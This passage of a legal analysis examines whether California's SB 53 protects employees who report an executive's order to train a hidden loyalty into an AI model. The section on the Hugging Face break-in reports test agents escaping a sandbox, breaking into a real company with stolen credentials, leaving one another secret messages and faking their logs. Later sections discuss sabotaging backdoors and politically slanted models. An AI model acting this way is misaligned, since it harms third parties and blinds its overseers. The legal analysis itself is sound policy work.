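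Critics, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), say SB 53 is too weak to serve as a national model. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called for a federal law that would let agencies set safety standards and would require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI also doubted that a law like SB 53 could keep up with the technology. Such criticism is awkward for an employee because critics who call the law too narrow agree with the company about what it covers. However, a court would give little weight to either side's policy papers.

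### From July to September 2025

The definition of catastrophic risk changed a good deal in the last two months before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill for a hearing on 16 July, so readers can compare the July version with the one that passed.

| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people | Wider |
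| Source of the harm | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | The capacity to conduct one or assist in one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
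| Exclusions | None in the definition | Information available elsewhere, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software, loss of share value | Narrower |
| What an employee may report | Activities that "pose a catastrophic risk" | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk | Narrower |

The July version put its list in a separate definition of "dangerous capability", which meant a model's capacity to do certain things. By September the drafters had folded the list into the definition of catastrophic risk and described what the model is doing instead of what it can do. The clauses on weapons and evasion stayed much the same. The committee's September analysis counts the merger among several ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Only the lower casualty figure clearly helps whistleblowers.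 (The amendments also reduced the number of people whom the chapter protects.)

Several of the deleted phrases would have been useful to someone reporting a hidden loyalty. A coding agent that plants a weakness for a human to exploit later is assisting in a cyberattack, even if it does not carry one out. Commercial bias that deceives customers out of money over a year looks like a scheme or course of conduct, but a company can now argue that each sale is a separate incident. "Any serious or violent felony" would have covered kidnapping and arson, which an armed seizure of power might well involve.

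California courts often treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that the law shouldn't be read as if they were still there. That principle counts against an employee who argues that millions of small nudges add up to a single incident, and it's hard to see a good answer to it.

The amendment in the last row of the table also weakens part of the broad reading. In the July version, reporting a catastrophic risk was enough for protection. The drafters then added the requirement of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and a court will be reluctant to read those words as adding nothing. Wiener's statement in the September analysis still described the protection as covering reports that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". He may have thought the new words changed little, or his office may not have updated the statement.

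But the drafts don't show that the legislature rejected protection for reports of hidden loyalties. The July list did not include deceiving users, political bias or concentration of power, so the legislature had nothing of that kind to delete. The analyses establish only that the committee's members heard about powerful people using AI for propaganda. The members may have thought election law should deal with it, or perhaps nobody suggested adding it. Neither analysis discusses an executive who orders the company's own model to serve him. A court could fairly conclude that the legislature wanted a short list and made it shorter, but not that it had considered this kind of order and decided to leave the employee unprotected.

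### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July and September, the drafters also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version would have required companies to report any deception a model used to evade its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke the deception. The final version adds that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The difference mattered within a year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

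KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could test how well they hacked. It kept the models in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down itself. It announced the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

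In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI let the investigators study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

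Before that report came out, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, however, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

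Cal OES identified in neither statement which condition the hack failed to meet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered the possibilities in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI in July. Since the hack had injured nobody and cost relatively little, the only remaining possibility was a deception incident. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company knew at the time whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of faked logs makes deception much easier to show now than when Snow spoke. Arnold and Llerena considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and relatively small losses falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

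The law's exception applies only to a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED goes too far in describing the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI had designed a test of hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. The test wasn't designed to see whether models would deceive OpenAI and attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and considered this a defect in the law. If companies have to report only after large-scale harm, the government will learn little that it couldn't read in the news. They would require companies to report the theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and would let officials adjust the rules as they learn more.

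New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same gap, because they define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The shared definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds. The California committee's staff compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that was awaiting the New York governor's decision in September 2025, and found that the two defined the relevant risks similarly. The main differences they noted were that New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, allowed much larger fines and protected contractors as well as employees. A court in one of these states would probably consider how a court in another had read the shared wording, but none of the three definitions mentions deceiving users or concentrating power.

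### The Attorney General and OpenAI respond

Other officials continued to pursue the matter after the Cal OES answer. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter saying it might have broken state and federal law. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 21 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

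California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, mentions a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether the industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, all of which are broader fields of law than SB 53.

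On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the case rests on state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and to make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

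In August, OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law, but its request would do little about hidden loyalties. The wording that The Next Web quotes refers to "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls". Code sabotage comes close to that, but a chatbot that favours the chief executive's candidates doesn't bypass anyone's security controls. Some people also suspected a commercial motive in the request. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from new ones, though he also thought such protections might be necessary.

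### An incident report and a whistleblower's report

A company defending against a retaliation claim would certainly cite the Hugging Face case. It would argue that if hundreds of agents can attack a real business without crossing the state's threshold, an order that nobody has carried out can't cross it either. But the two thresholds measure different things.

Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI had gone to the Attorney General in June, while the agents were escaping their sandbox. Nobody had been hurt, but the danger category is about risk. The employee could have pointed out that models with their safety filters off were already carrying out cyberattacks, and that the next target might be a hospital network or a power company. The employee might not have won, but the lack of a reportable incident wouldn't have settled the case.

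The Cal OES answer would matter more if it rested on the deception incident, the only one of the four that uses catastrophic risk to measure danger instead of harm. Snow may have meant that the hack did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee would have to take that seriously, because the danger category uses the same defined term. Even so, a risk can exist without an incident showing that it has increased. A company's models could pose a large risk that everyone already knew about, and a new incident might reveal nothing further.

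Snow's answer also carries less weight because of its source. California courts give more respect to an agency's interpretation when the agency has considered the question carefully and is responsible for the provision. Snow was answering questions at a hearing, and Cal OES does not handle whistleblowers' reports, which go to the Attorney General among others. The Attorney General's lawsuit over the same events describes a company that knowingly endangered the public, and his office now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Nuisance law has no billion-dollar threshold, so this doesn't show that the Attorney General sees a catastrophic risk, but it does show that state officials can consider conduct dangerous without considering it a reportable incident.

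The comparison has another weakness that matters more for hidden loyalties. The break-in was a cyberattack that, according to published accounts, no human had directed at Hugging Face. It was therefore the sort of conduct the definition lists, but it didn't cause harm on the required scale. Giving politically slanted chatbot answers isn't on the list, however much harm it causes. The official response to the hack therefore gives almost no support to the closed-list argument, which has to rely on the wording and the drafting history.

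### The November 2026 proposals

California may soon rewrite parts of the law. On 18 November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations its Government Operations Agency prepared with Cal OES and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the main ones. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

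*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, lists the most relevant proposals. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical one. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, which would help a contractor who prepared the training data for a hidden loyalty or an engineer who resigned over one.

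In the Governor of California's collection of reactions, *What they are saying* (2026), the auditing nonprofit AVERI endorses a proposal to count a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. More companies would then have to publish and follow a framework. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the section on incident reporting was close to what he would have recommended, but that much would depend on the wording of the legislation.

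Neither the governor's summary nor the CalMatters list mentions changing the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, or the two subjects that an employee may report. Wider incident reporting could help indirectly, because a company that failed to report a newly covered incident would be breaking the law, and an employee could report that. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" once he takes office in January. If they enact only the changes in the summary and the list, more people will be able to report a danger, but the risk from an order to give a model a hidden loyalty will still have to involve one of the same three kinds of conduct to count as catastrophic.

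## The case that the order is reportable as a breach of the Act

An employee who reports a violation of the Act instead of a danger doesn't have to fit the order into one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to meet a casualty threshold or identify a specific danger either. If the company has published a falsehood that the Act forbids, or broken a promise that the Act makes binding, the employee can report that without working out what the loyal model might do.

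Some of the law's supporters wanted whistleblowers to be protected when they report a breach of the Act. Anthropic argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that it should be illegal for an AI lab to lie about following its own safety framework, partly because this would create "a clear legal violation" to which existing whistleblower laws could apply. LawAI considers the larger number of reportable issues the main success of SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

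After an order to build a hidden loyalty, the company might make a false statement about catastrophic risk, depart from its framework or fail to report a critical safety incident. Any of these would violate the Act, but the employee would sometimes have to prove a catastrophic risk before they could prove the violation.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

The Act bans every frontier developer from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the documents the Act requires.

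Companies publish statements that a hidden loyalty could make false. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers or users don't want.) Suppose another company published the same sentence while its chief executive had staff training a coding agent to sabotage a power network's software. An engineer who knew about the training would have good reason to think the sentence was false.

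Suppose the executive had ordered the political slant instead. Biased answers about an election aren't on the list of conduct, so the slant poses no catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, and a statement that the company's models pose little such risk is still true. The company has deceived its users, but not about catastrophic risk. Its silence about the slant can mislead people about catastrophic risk only if the slant bears on that risk, which the employee was hoping not to have to prove.

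This argument is circular for most hidden loyalties, but it still helps the employee. A false statement about catastrophic risk violates the Act even if the danger isn't specific and threatens only property. An employee who reports an order to steal several billion dollars therefore doesn't need to persuade a court that financial loss is a matter of public health or safety.

The ban on false statements about *managing* catastrophic risk is more promising. Suppose a company writes that independent reviewers examine every change to its training data, but the chief executive has secretly exempted one project. The statement is false whatever the project does. The company would reply that the falsehood isn't material, because an exemption for a harmless project wouldn't matter to anyone worried about mass casualties. The employee could answer that if the chief executive can secretly switch off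 the safeguards, nobody can rely on them for dangerous projects either. The employee's argument seems stronger, at least if the company had presented the safeguard as important.

An executive who ordered the hidden loyalty can hardly rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the staff who wrote the statement may have known nothing about the order. The company's defence would then depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

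When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's "intended uses", and LawAI treats a report that lacks required information as a violation that employees can report. An employee could argue that if the company built a chatbot partly to win votes for the executive's candidates, then winning votes is one of its intended uses and the report should have listed it. This reading is rather strained, because the phrase appears in a list with the release date and the supported languages, and it most naturally means the tasks that customers are supposed to use the model for. Still, the argument applies to every frontier developer and doesn't depend on catastrophic risk or the amount of harm.

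### Breaking the company's own framework

A large frontier developer violates the Act simply by failing to follow its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to have two people approve any change to a model's weights, and the chief executive has an engineer make a change without that approval. The company has broken its commitment even if the only result is a chatbot that recommends the company's products. An employee can report the missing approval without estimating how many deaths the model might cause.

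This argument works for promises about procedure, but the circularity returns when a promise is about results. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough further safeguards. To show that a hidden loyalty broke that promise, the employee would have to show that it raised those risks, and by how much.

A company could also argue that some of its promises aren't part of the framework. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise about anything else might not bind the company even if it appears in the same document. OpenAI's document raises this problem because it also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", which includes "election interference" and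 campaigns to sway public opinion. That describes the political slant order quite well, though OpenAI could say that the category is there only for the European code. The employee could reply that OpenAI calls the document "our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law and doesn't exempt any part of it.

Winning that argument might not help the employee much, because OpenAI promises very little about manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no risk tiers for the category, and expects to deal with influence operations mainly through safeguards such as monitoring after release. An order to slant a chatbot matches the risk OpenAI describes but doesn't clearly break any promise about it.

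The code sabotage order fits the framework more easily. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, and its examples for the middle tier include a model that can insert "subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". If OpenAI trained a coding agent to do that and then placed it in the lowest tier, it would have misapplied its own framework, although it could dispute this to some extent because it calls most of these tiers exploratory too.

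Companies can also withdraw a promise. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework, the older internal policy it still relies on. Under the Act, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. At OpenAI, executive leadership can propose a change, the legal department oversees the process, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees any material update. A chief executive who removed an inconvenient promise before ordering a hidden loyalty would therefore leave a public record of the change.

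### Promises about insiders

Every framework must cover internal governance as well as the security of unreleased weights. OpenAI's framework has several promises that might be relevant to a leader's order:

- *Model weights.* OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and access controls, for which it gives "multi-party approval, and detailed logging" among its examples.
- *Access.* Only authorized personnel may reach a model's parameters through an interface, and OpenAI regularly reviews the controls on that access.
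- *Insiders.* The company screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors for anomalous activity.
- *Governance.* It carries out "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group.

These promises seem aimed at spies and rogue employees. If the chief executive gets two engineers to approve a training run without telling them its purpose, OpenAI has arguably kept its promise of multi-party approval. The employee has a much better case if somebody turned off the logging or hid the loyalty from the Safety Advisory Group, because OpenAI would then have accepted the model's risks based on deliberately incomplete information.

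*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, argues that executives deserve more scrutiny than other insiders. When AI capabilities jump, leaders of frontier companies may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own systems. OpenAI's framework has no separate safeguard against executives.

Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, and describes how the company protects model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a separate document, which the company calls a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

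The difference matters because the voluntary policy comes closer to addressing a leader's order. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect its models against insiders up to and including the chief executive, who could give such an order. But this recommendation doesn't commit Anthropic to do so itself, and breaking a voluntary policy doesn't violate the Act. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following the policy, however, an employee could report that as a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

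Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values that the company wants its models to have, isn't a framework either. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Training Claude to help Anthropic's chief executive seize power would plainly contradict the constitution. But it would violate the Act only if it also made a public statement about catastrophic risk false, or if Anthropic had promised in its framework to train its models according to the constitution.

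Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the other large developers' policies that were current in November 2025: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. All three companies have since published or updated fuller versions. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all three policies included commitments to secure model weights against theft. Those commitments do little for an employee reporting a hidden loyalty, because a company can protect its weights from theft while its own staff train the loyalty into them.

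*Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has yet to make, so how much these companies must promise is still unsettled. If a company commits to less, an employee will have a harder time showing that it has broken a commitment.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a company's compliance with its framework began within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that this rating called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared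 to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had said that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but it also said it had no definitive test for it and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment.

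The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. No public ruling or penalty has followed.

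Nobody knows yet how a court would treat an ambiguous framework. The company writes the framework and is the first to interpret it, which clearly favours the company. But the good-faith exception covers only statements. If OpenAI sincerely misunderstood its framework, that might excuse it for saying it had complied, but the Act has no similar excuse for failing to comply.

Ambiguity is less of a problem for a whistleblower than for the Attorney General, who would have to prove the violation to collect a penalty. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that one occurred. If a company admits that its wording is unclear and an outside lawyer reads it as the employee does, a court could easily find the employee's reading reasonable, even if it prefers the company's.

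The Midas Project made a similar accusation in September, after OpenAI had published its new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with the law.

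OpenAI could answer that it commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But it also commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in its model reports. An outsider can see that the tiers are missing, but would find it much harder to learn whether staff assigned them privately or never did the work, which an employee could know. The same would be true if a company had skipped a promised review to keep anyone from finding a hidden loyalty.

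### Unreported incidents

A company also violates the Act if it fails to report a critical safety incident, but a hidden loyalty will rarely cause one before anyone uses the model. The only type of incident that can occur before anyone is harmed is deception by the model, and it counts only if catastrophic risk has materially increased. The employee would therefore still have to show that the risk meets the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

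Once a model is in use, the threshold can be much lower than for the danger category. Loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorized modification of its weights, is reportable if it injures even one person. Suppose a coding agent obeys the code sabotage order and plants a weakness in a hospital's software, and the resulting failure injures a patient. The company may have to report this even though the harm is far below 50 casualties. That depends on whether a model that does what the chief executive wants counts as out of control, or whether a change the chief executive ordered counts as unauthorized. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would treat unauthorized, deliberate and malicious modification of a model's weights as an incident, apparently even if no one is hurt.

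The company normally has 15 days to report an incident, so an employee who complains the next morning may do so before the company has broken any rule about it. LawAI expects that, except in cases of deception, the 24-hour duty to report imminent danger will help employees mostly when some harm has already happened and more is imminent.

Employees could also report directly to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* has a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. But section 1107.1 doesn't name Cal OES as a recipient, so an employee who used the portal would probably have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency only if they concern a violation of law. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public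 is optional.

### "Has violated"

The breach category requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer "has violated" the Act, whereas the danger category covers activities that "pose" a danger. If an engineer reports the chief executive's order the day it is given, there may not yet be a breach to report, because the Act doesn't forbid planning a violation.

How soon a violation occurs depends on the duty. The company may not publish a false statement until it releases the model, perhaps months after the order. It could violate its framework much earlier, perhaps with the first training run that skips a promised approval. An employee who hears that colleagues have already started such a run could have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, even if the run had not started.

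The Act's duties also concern frontier models, so an employee who discovers a hidden loyalty in a smaller model would have trouble identifying a breach, though the danger category could still apply.

Suppose a start-up trains a model above the computing threshold but earned $400 million last year, too little to count as a large developer. It has no framework to break, and it appears to face no civil penalty under the Act for breaking the duties that do bind it, because the penalty section names only large developers. Its covered employees can still report such a violation, since section 1107.1 covers violations of the Act whether or not anyone could fine the developer.

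### Covered employees

Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), repeats this definition and lists the four kinds of incident but doesn't name any jobs that qualify. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. The narrowest reading it considers would cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

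The employee most likely to receive the order is a post-training engineer, who adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. An engineer whose job includes teaching models not to deceive their developers or carry out cyberattacks is managing the risk of critical safety incidents and should be covered. An engineer who only makes the model's answers shorter or friendlier probably isn't covered, although both may see the same suspicious examples in the same data. A court might consider the engineer's actual work rather than the job title.

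A security engineer who protects the weights has a stronger claim, because their job is to prevent the first incident on the Labor Code's list. LawAI's broad reading would also cover other information security staff. A company would object that someone who looks after office laptops isn't managing the risk of AI accidents, and it would probably win on that point.

The company's notices might settle some doubts about whether an employee is covered. A developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. An employee who has acknowledged an individual notice can argue that the company itself regarded them as covered, but a workplace display provides no such evidence.

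The definition was much wider until shortly before the bill passed. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener told the outlet he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

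These amendments make it harder to argue for a broad reading of "covered employee". The legislature replaced a draft that protected everyone with one that protected a few, so a court is unlikely to read the definition as including nearly all of a company's staff. Critical safety incidents determine which jobs are covered, but a covered employee can report a danger before any incident has happened. The Public Press therefore goes too far in reporting that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt.

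Contractors lost the most. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a good lawyer could argue that the law covers some of them, and LawAI thinks the argument might work for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. California's general employment test may help, because except in some occupations, the Labor Code treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI company would find this hard to show about a freelancer who prepares its training data. But a worker at a separate data supplier is normally that supplier's employee, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter binds only frontier developers.

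Outside organizations that test models are in an even worse position. Ganz and Koch report that protection for them was dropped at the last minute, so a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop a tester from reporting what it finds.

### Section 1102.5 and refusing the order

Employees who aren't covered can still report a breach of the Act under section 1102.5, a right that SB 53 expressly preserves. That section also requires only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The same part of SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures under section 1102.5, as an archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows.

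The engineer who makes a chatbot friendlier therefore can't safely report a catastrophic danger, but can report that colleagues skipped an approval the company's framework requires. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of violations of other laws. A company that tells users its chatbot is neutral while secretly slanting it may be breaking consumer-protection law, even if it hasn't broken the Act.

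| Person | Can report a catastrophic danger under SB 53? | Can report a breach of the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training engineer who works on safety | Probably | Yes |
| Post-training engineer who works only on style | Probably not | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Probably | Yes |
| Freelancer who prepares training data | Only if legally an employee, and with the right duties | Only if legally an employee |
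| Outside testing organization | No | No |

In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 can protect a report even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation. An employee could therefore be protected for raising an objection with the chief executive who gave the order, if there was already a violation.

If nobody has carried out the order yet, the most useful part of section 1102.5 may be its protection for refusing to take part. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for refusing to participate in an activity that "would result in" a violation of a state or federal statute. An engineer who refuses to start the training run can therefore be protected before the company has breached anything. SB 53's own chapter protects disclosures but has no equivalent rule for refusals.

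The refusal rule is also stricter because it doesn't mention reasonable cause to believe, so an engineer who refuses may have to be right that the work would break the law. That is easy to show for an order to steal money. For the political slant, the engineer might have to prove that training the chatbot would break a particular promise in the framework or a law outside SB 53. If the engineer's only objection is that the order is dangerous, section 1102.5 doesn't protect the refusal. But a covered employee who also reports the danger to a superior may have a claim under SB 53 for the report.

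## Whether the chief executive's order is the developer's own act

Three provisions of SB 53 depend on who "the frontier developer" is: the evasion clause in the definition of catastrophic risk, the critical safety incident for unauthorized changes to a model's weights, and the deception incident. If a chief executive secretly has staff train a loyalty into a model, all three raise the question of whether the executive counts as the developer.

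A company would say that the chief executive's order is its own act, because a corporation can approve a training run, or know about one, only through people, and the chief executive is the most senior of them. On this view, a model that obeys the chief executive is under the developer's control, a change the chief executive ordered is authorized, and nobody can deceive the developer about a loyalty the chief executive asked for.

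The employee would answer that the developer is the company, and the chief executive only works for it. If the executive hides the order from the board, the security team and the auditors, the company has never agreed to it, and the model is bypassing the company's controls.

The Act's wording helps the employee a little. In the text that AGORA archived, a frontier developer is "a person who has trained" a frontier model, which in practice means the corporation that employs the staff and pays for the computers. The Act treats anyone who controls a developer as an "affiliate", a separate person in law. The rule that keeps a report away from an accused officer also implies that the officer and the company are different. Frameworks must cover "unauthorized modification" of weights by "internal" parties, so working at the company can't by itself make a change authorized. But the legislature wrote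 none of these provisions to settle this question, and the definition of an affiliate matters only for counting a developer's revenue.

The employee also has to avoid portraying the order as purely the executive's private act. The danger category requires a danger from "the frontier developer's activities", so the company could then argue that the developer did nothing dangerous. That argument would probably fail because the company still develops and releases the model, whatever the executive has secretly added to it, just as a car maker still makes the car if a manager has secretly weakened the brakes.

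### What a chief executive has authority to do

Agency law decides when one person's acts and knowledge count as another's. An agent acts for a principal, which can be a person or a company (researchers on hidden loyalties instead use "principal" to mean the beneficiary of the loyalty). No known court decision applies these rules to SB 53. A court would probably start from the cases below, but they concern contracts and fraud, so applying them to a hidden loyalty is an inference.

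The word "unauthorized" points to actual authority. Under the California Civil Code's *Article 2. Authority Of Agents* (2009), this is the authority that a principal intentionally gives an agent, or intentionally or carelessly lets the agent believe they have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American case law, makes actual authority depend on whether the agent reasonably believes the principal wants the act done. According to Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, the agent must interpret the principal's wishes in light of their fiduciary duty, roughly the duty to put the principal's interests first.

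A chief executive's authority comes mainly from the board and the bylaws. The California Court of Appeal (1931) repeated an older ruling that a president can't bind a corporation by contract "merely because he is president". (Many AI companies are incorporated elsewhere, so a California court might look to another state's law for the powers of their officers.)

Boards usually delegate a great deal, and deciding how a model should behave is ordinary business for the head of an AI company. The company therefore has a good argument that the chief executive may order most kinds of training. It is much harder to believe that an executive could reasonably think the board wanted a model that secretly served the executive, and hiding the order suggests that the executive didn't think so. Under the California Civil Code, general authority, "however broad", also doesn't allow an agent to define the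 scope of their own agency or violate certain duties of a trustee, including loyalty.

An officer can bind a company without actual authority. In *Snukal v. Flightways Manufacturing, Inc.* (2000), Kirt Lyle, the company's president, chief financial officer and secretary, leased a house in Malibu in the company's name and lived there. A director testified that the company had never authorized the lease, and Lyle had told the board that he was house-sitting. The Supreme Court of California still held the company to the lease, because a statute protects outsiders who rely on the signatures of certain senior officers and don't know that the officers lack authority.

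The statute in *Snukal* protected the landlord, but it did not mean that the board had approved Lyle's lease. So the case gives limited support to a company that might cite it to show that its chief executive's acts are its own. In a law on the security of model weights, whether a change is "unauthorized" more naturally depends on whether the company actually permitted it than on whether an outsider might have thought it did.

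### What the company knows

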